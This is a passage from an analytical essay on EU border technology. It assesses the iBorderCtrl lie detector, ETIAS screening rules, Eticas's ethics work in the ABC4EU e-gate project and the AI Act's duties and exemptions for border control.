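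This safeguard depends on officers being willing to disagree with the score. CORDIS also says the system was meant to reduce "subjective errors by human agents", so officers would have to overrule a tool promoted as more objective than they are. In the illustration, an officer who trusted the flags would suspect about 2,500 honest people. Another might question hundreds of flagged travellers, find one or two liars and start ignoring the flags, which would make the tool useless.

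Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, ask whether authorities could justify using the detector at all. They first examine the theory behind it, which draws on the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that people cannot fully control some brief facial expressions, so these can reveal a lie. Other psychologists think such expressions may show suppressed emotion, or that emotional expression varies with culture and circumstances. O'Shea and colleagues reply that their network learns patterns from examples and does not depend on a psychological explanation in the way other lie detectors do.

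That reply has some force, and Minkin and Brandner accept that a tool could be useful even if experts disagreed about why it worked. Its accuracy would then have to justify its use, and they argue that it should outperform human experts. They compare the detector's average accuracy of 74.6% with 76.7% for trained parole officers in one study. Untrained people score about 54%, only slightly better than guessing.

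The gap of two percentage points proves little because the studies used different people and different lies, and border guards may perform worse than parole officers. A tool that is no more accurate than experts could also help them by catching liars they miss. But the developers had not established an advantage over trained staff, since their experiment included no human judges.

Eticas also says scholars have criticized current facial recognition as inaccurate and biased. Silent Talker tries to infer a state of mind from movement rather than match faces, so applying that criticism to it requires evidence about lie detection itself.

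### The unpublished pilots

The border trials could have provided measurements to replace some of these arguments. CORDIS reports that they "validated the basic concept" and produced promising results, but it gives no error rate. Apart from academic papers, it lists only flyers, communication reports and a web portal as public outputs.

AlgorithmWatch obtained some of the project's other documents, heavily redacted. One redacted passage concerned the ethical implications of false positives, so the project had considered a harm that Eticas raised, but the public can't read its assessment. Breyer sued for fuller access and obtained about 45 partly released documents. According to AlgorithmWatch, the Court of Justice of the EU held that commercial interests outweighed the public interest, and Breyer lost an appeal.

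When Rinaldi and Teo reviewed the field in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Border and Migration Control* (2025), emotion recognition had only reached the testing stage at EU borders. Large-scale harm to travellers is therefore still a prediction, although the secrecy around iBorderCtrl is documented.

The European Commission said in 2021 that it had not expected iBorderCtrl to deliver ready-made products, but a project document that AlgorithmWatch obtained gives the objective as real products on the market. Parts of the idea have continued in other EU-funded research, including TRESSPASS, a later project that developed a module to search video interviews for movements such as smiling and blinking, on the hypothesis that they can indicate insincerity or nervousness. porCausa's *Fronteras inteligentes democracias negligentes* (2026), a Spanish report on border technology,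 says that several of iBorderCtrl's industrial partners now work on new surveillance projects with money from the same European fund.

### ETIAS screening rules

ETIAS will not analyse faces for lies. Its screening rules, unlike Silent Talker's neural network, can be written out in words. An auditor could therefore read a rule and ask why it treats two applicants differently, though the applicants may never see it.

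Eticas's warning about geographic bias applies to ETIAS, and the system's own advisers share the concern. The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board gave "nationality" and "country and city of residence" as examples of prohibited risk indicators, according to Statewatch's *Europe’s uncertain plans for rolling out the automated border system ETIAS*. Either can stand in for race or ethnic origin. The board cited Detroit, where about 80% of residents are African American. A rule that singled out Detroit would mainly affect Black applicants even if the form never asked about race.

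Officials can nevertheless use traits such as nationality and place of residence to build the rules. The two positions are compatible only if a trait that is unacceptable alone can be acceptable in a narrow combination backed by evidence. But a combination can also hide the problem. A rule for young hotel workers from Detroit looks more specific than a rule for everyone from Detroit, yet most of the people it flags may still be Black.

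The ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board includes representatives of Frontex, FRA and the EU's data protection bodies (Riehle 2025, *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*). A separate Screening Board may ask for its opinion on the rules, according to Frontex's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board*. The guidance board's members have looked at discrimination before launch, which weakens any claim that nobody considered rights in time, but the board has no veto and officials can reject its advice.

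FRA reported that in April 2026 the board discussed how to evaluate the rules before and after they come into use. There are no live results yet because ETIAS has not opened. Officials could use the delay to run draft rules on past travel records and compare how often they flag people from different countries and cities. This would reveal uneven treatment, but it would be much less useful for checking whether the flags were right, because few past records show whether a traveller posed a risk.

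## Impact assessment, audit and redress

Galdon-Clavell ended her *Nature* article, which DataEthics reprinted, with a list of proposed changes and wrote that the tools for all of them already existed. She did not ask governments to scrap e-gates or the planned databases. She seldom specified who should make the changes, so the middle column below is inferred from who controls each part of a border.

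| What she asked for | Who would have to act | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of the effects on travellers, guards, member states and society | The European Commission before it proposes a system; the authorities that run it afterwards | Discrimination and lost rights that nobody looked for in advance |
| Privacy-enhancing technology | Legislators, who decide what data to keep; suppliers, who design the equipment | Exposure and reuse of fingerprints, faces and travel histories |
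| Oversight and security audits of contractors | Authorities that outsource data processing; data protection regulators | Leaks and misuse of data in private hands |
| Channels for redress | National border authorities and eu-LISA | False positives and wrong records that a traveller can't contest at the gate |
| More training and a review of staffing | National border forces | Guards who can't explain a gate's decision or help the person it rejects |
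| Clearer signs | Airports and border forces | Confusion, and people handing over biometrics without knowing why |

The law limits what privacy-enhancing technology can do at the border. An automated gate can compare a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip and then delete the new image. The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) can't work like that, because legislators decided that it should keep each traveller's file for years. Engineers can encrypt the file and restrict who opens it, but legislators would have to change the law for it to be kept for less time.

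Assessment is her broadest and least specific demand. She doesn't say who should carry it out, whether the public should see it, or what findings would justify stopping a project. By then, her own company had spent about three years doing this kind of work inside a border project, so there is a case to check the idea against.

### What Eticas did in ABC4EU

In a 2016 conference abstract, *Smart borders*, Galdon-Clavell proposed to use ABC4EU, an "industry-led, EC-funded" project, to study how social values and fundamental rights can be designed into technology. Her methods were focus groups, technological auditing and societal impact assessment. She also warned that new forms of "mechanical sorting" at airports reinforce social divisions.

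ABC4EU began in January 2014 with 15 partners from eight EU countries, including technology companies, universities and border forces. They wanted to harmonise e-gates, open them to third-country nationals and connect them to a prototype of the EES. They tested early versions, redesigned them and tested again. The test sites included the airports of Madrid and Lisbon, the port of Algeciras and the land crossing at Calafat in Romania.

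CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* sets out the legal and ethical work, which went roughly as follows:

1. A legal review mapped EU law, and the law of selected member states, on borders, privacy and data protection.
2. Case studies looked at earlier e-gates, entry-exit systems and registered traveller programmes, in Europe and elsewhere, for problems that might recur.
3. Impact maps set people's guaranteed rights against the functions of each device. A map for a fingerprint reader might, for example, set the right to equal treatment against the fact that some people have no usable prints.
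4. The team turned this material into a method for developers, and designers and engineers received training in privacy and social effects.
5. The ethics partners then reviewed the project's other work packages, the blocks into which it divided its tasks.

CORDIS does not identify which partners carried out the first three steps. It reports that Eticas later studied how the gates would handle personal data and surveyed travellers during the pilots, 39 in the early tests and 217 in the final ones. Eticas researchers also watched people use the equipment, wrote the consent forms and helped draft the notice to Spain's data protection authority.

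The ethics team reviewed the early gate designs and found little evidence that the gates improved security, saved money or made crossing more convenient, which raises the question of whether they were worth building. The team also found no specific legal basis for automated checks, and a conflict with the rule against systematically checking EU citizens. Legislators ended that conflict in 2017 by dropping the rule, so engineers never had to adapt a gate to it.

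The designs did change between the two rounds of pilots, and some of the changes protected travellers:

- The first EES prototype had no way to enrol people who could not give a full set of fingerprints, such as amputees. In the final version, an officer could exempt them temporarily or permanently.
- The first version could open a separate file for each passport a person held. The final one kept a single account per person and searched for duplicates.
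- When a known traveller entered again, the final version checked for an earlier entry with no recorded exit.

CORDIS attributes the fingerprint exemption to the trials, presents the other two as added features and credits none of them to Eticas. Eticas's researchers observed travellers during those trials and may well have noticed the same problem. CORDIS also reports that the partners took the social and ethical work into account when they wrote the functional requirements for some of the systems. This suggests the work had some influence, but it can't be traced to a particular change in a gate. The clearest results of Eticas's work are that the partners obtained informed consent for the experiments and notified regulators.

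The last two changes dealt with faults that travellers have since encountered in the real EES, including the man at Schiphol who had several files and Jojo Moyes, whose exit record was missing. A prototype that looks for duplicates is little help if officers at a busy crossing skip the fingerprints it needs. The benefits of good design in a pilot therefore depend on how border forces run the finished system, when the ethics team is no longer involved.

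For the Calafat pilot, the Romanian police asked for a non-disclosure agreement, which Eticas drew up for the partners to sign. Police may have good reasons to keep border systems confidential, but a reviewer who signs such an agreement can't tell the public everything they found.

### Whether ethics work legitimises the system

Some critics think researchers should not do this work at all. Akkerman (2026) argues in *Border Labs* that ethics checks in EU-funded border research help to justify projects that exist to keep people out. The report was written for the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel and the Transnational Institute, where Galdon-Clavell worked earlier in her career. Akkerman aims this criticism mainly at universities, but a consultancy paid to assess a border project is in much the same position.

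Part of the objection is procedural. Applicants for EU research money first assess the ethics of their own proposal, so they have to report problems that could lose them the grant. Commission staff or outside experts then screen the proposal. Auditors review a project while it is under way only if an earlier stage required an audit, and they rely on information from the people they are auditing. The Commission does not publish the names of the experts it hires for a given project.

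The rest of the criticism concerns scope, which better procedure would not fix. According to Akkerman, the EU's guide for applicants deals mostly with research participants, personal data and safety, and treats misuse as technology reaching the wrong hands or serving an unintended purpose. Under that definition, a member state that uses a detection system as intended, to stop people before they can ask for asylum, is not misusing it. Akkerman's example is FOLDOUT, a project to detect people crossing borders in difficult terrain. Under its guidelines, the design should always ensure the fundamental rights of the people detected, but the developers would have no control over what border guards did next.

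This criticism applies only partly to ABC4EU. Its ethics partners reviewed designs over several years instead of just filling in a form at the start. They also wrote that evidence for the gates' benefits was scarce, which a team that merely supplied approval would be unlikely to do. But the pilots went ahead. CORDIS describes no power for the ethics team to halt them, and because the project's stated purpose was to improve e-gates, it would have had no way to act on a recommendation not to build them.

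In 2017 Galdon-Clavell held that qualities such as dignity and proportionality are "difficult, but not impossible" to translate into engineering, and that such matters could not be left to technology providers alone. The fingerprint exemption supports her first point, whoever proposed it. Once someone noticed that the system was designed for people with ten fingers, an engineer could fix it. Proportionality is harder, because whether the state should store the fingerprints of every short-stay visitor is a question about the system's purpose, which engineers cannot settle by changing the software.

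On the second point, she has support from a group that is usually critical of border technology. AlgorithmWatch's *How to Rethink Tech in Migration* (2024) reports on a workshop of academics, journalists and campaigners in Berlin. The participants saw a risk that authorities would co-opt critics into repressive decisions, but they also concluded that criticising tools only after deployment would produce "limited results", and they wanted independent critics involved during development. But they also found that policymakers and the public can see evidence of harm and still support the technology, so a better impact study may change nothing.

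The disagreement depends largely on what would happen without the ethicist. If a ministry is going to buy the gates anyway, an ethicist who gets an exemption for amputees has done some good and little harm. If a funder or a parliament goes ahead because of the ethics report, the same work helps to build a system that might otherwise have failed. Nobody has shown which is true of ABC4EU. The objection applies much less to an assessor who can publish unfavourable findings and whose fee doesn't depend on the project continuing. The agreement at Calafat is a reason to doubt that Eticas always had that freedom.

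In a declaration with the *Nature* article, Galdon-Clavell disclosed that she directed a company that received funding to research related issues. Her recommendations would create work for companies like hers. That doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but her claim that Eticas was helping firms to avoid discrimination needs confirmation from someone Eticas doesn't pay.

### What the AI Act requires at borders

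Seven years after the article, the EU adopted the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act turns several of Galdon-Clavell's requests into legal duties, most of them attached to uses it classes as "high-risk". In migration, asylum and border control, these are:

- lie detectors and similar tools, a category that would cover iBorderCtrl;
- tools that assess the security, health or irregular-migration risk posed by someone who intends to enter or has entered;
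- tools that help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
- tools that detect, recognise or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents.

The list, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), applies only "in so far as their use is permitted" under other law. Including lie detectors on it neither legalises nor bans them. The Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions, but not at borders.

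#### Exemptions and the closed register

The Act's high-risk rules largely exclude the technology at the centre of the 2017 article. The biometric category covers software that searches a whole database to identify someone, but not software that only verifies identity, as an e-gate does. Verification is less error-prone than identification, but the Act offers little help to a traveller whom an e-gate wrongly rejects.

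ETIAS is harder to classify. Its screening rules assess risk, which suggests it belongs on the high-risk list, but the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, and officials could write the ETIAS rules that way. The 2026 amendment complicates the argument for exclusion because its new list of AI types for certification bodies includes "expert and knowledge-based systems". If a court accepted the exclusion, a simple rule that flagged thousands of applicants could be exempt from duties that would apply to a machine-learning tool flagging the same people.

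When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely by their biometrics, two people must normally confirm the result separately before anyone acts on it, to guard against false matches. EU or national law can also exempt border control, migration, asylum and policing from this requirement if legislators consider it disproportionate.

Most high-risk systems on the Act's list go into a public EU database, but those for border control, migration and asylum go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. Public bodies in other areas must also file a summary of their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Border authorities don't have to file one, even in the closed section. Keeping a risk tool's exact settings secret may stop smugglers from gaming it, but that hardly explains why the public can't learn that the tool exists or what its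 assessment concluded.

#### When the duties begin

Almost none of the high-risk duties bind border authorities yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

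Systems already in use get longer:

| System | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New high-risk border or migration tool | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk tool for public authorities, already in use before that date | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| AI component of a large-scale IT system, in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The last deadline covers all five EU databases and the arrangements that connect them. The 2026 amendment did not change it, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows. Until that deadline, the periodic evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account.

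Under these dates, if eu-LISA puts an AI component of ETIAS into service in July 2027, it has until the end of 2030 to make the component comply. A component first put into service in 2028 must comply from the first day. A delayed launch might therefore protect applicants better, and the authorities have an incentive to finish early.

#### Her demands against the Act

The Act's rules on impact assessment come close to what Galdon-Clavell wanted. Before first using a high-risk system, a public authority will have to describe who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how people will supervise it and what happens if things go wrong. But the authority assesses itself, much as applicants for research funding do. Suppliers of lie detectors and risk tools for borders also certify their own products. The amendment also lets authorities reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments.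 This avoids duplicated work, but a study of data handling may contain little about discrimination.

The amendment helps with one of her concerns by allowing authorities, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias. A border force could use this data to check whether a risk tool flags Black travellers more often than others with similar records. However, the provision for authorities that use these tools does not require them to run the check.

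The Act's training requirement has become weaker on paper. The Act originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff sufficiently understood the AI they used. Since July 2026 organisations need only take measures to support that understanding, and the European Union states that they do not have to guarantee any specific level of it. This looser rule covers a guard beside an ordinary e-gate. A stricter rule will still apply to high-risk tools, requiring the people who supervise them to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

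The Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and, unless other law restricts the right, obtain an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. An explanation can expose a mistake, but it doesn't correct the record or allow the person to board a flight. The right to an explanation would not have helped Moyes, because software that counts days from a missing exit stamp probably isn't AI as the Act defines it. Someone in that position still has to request a correction under data protection law and the EES regulation.
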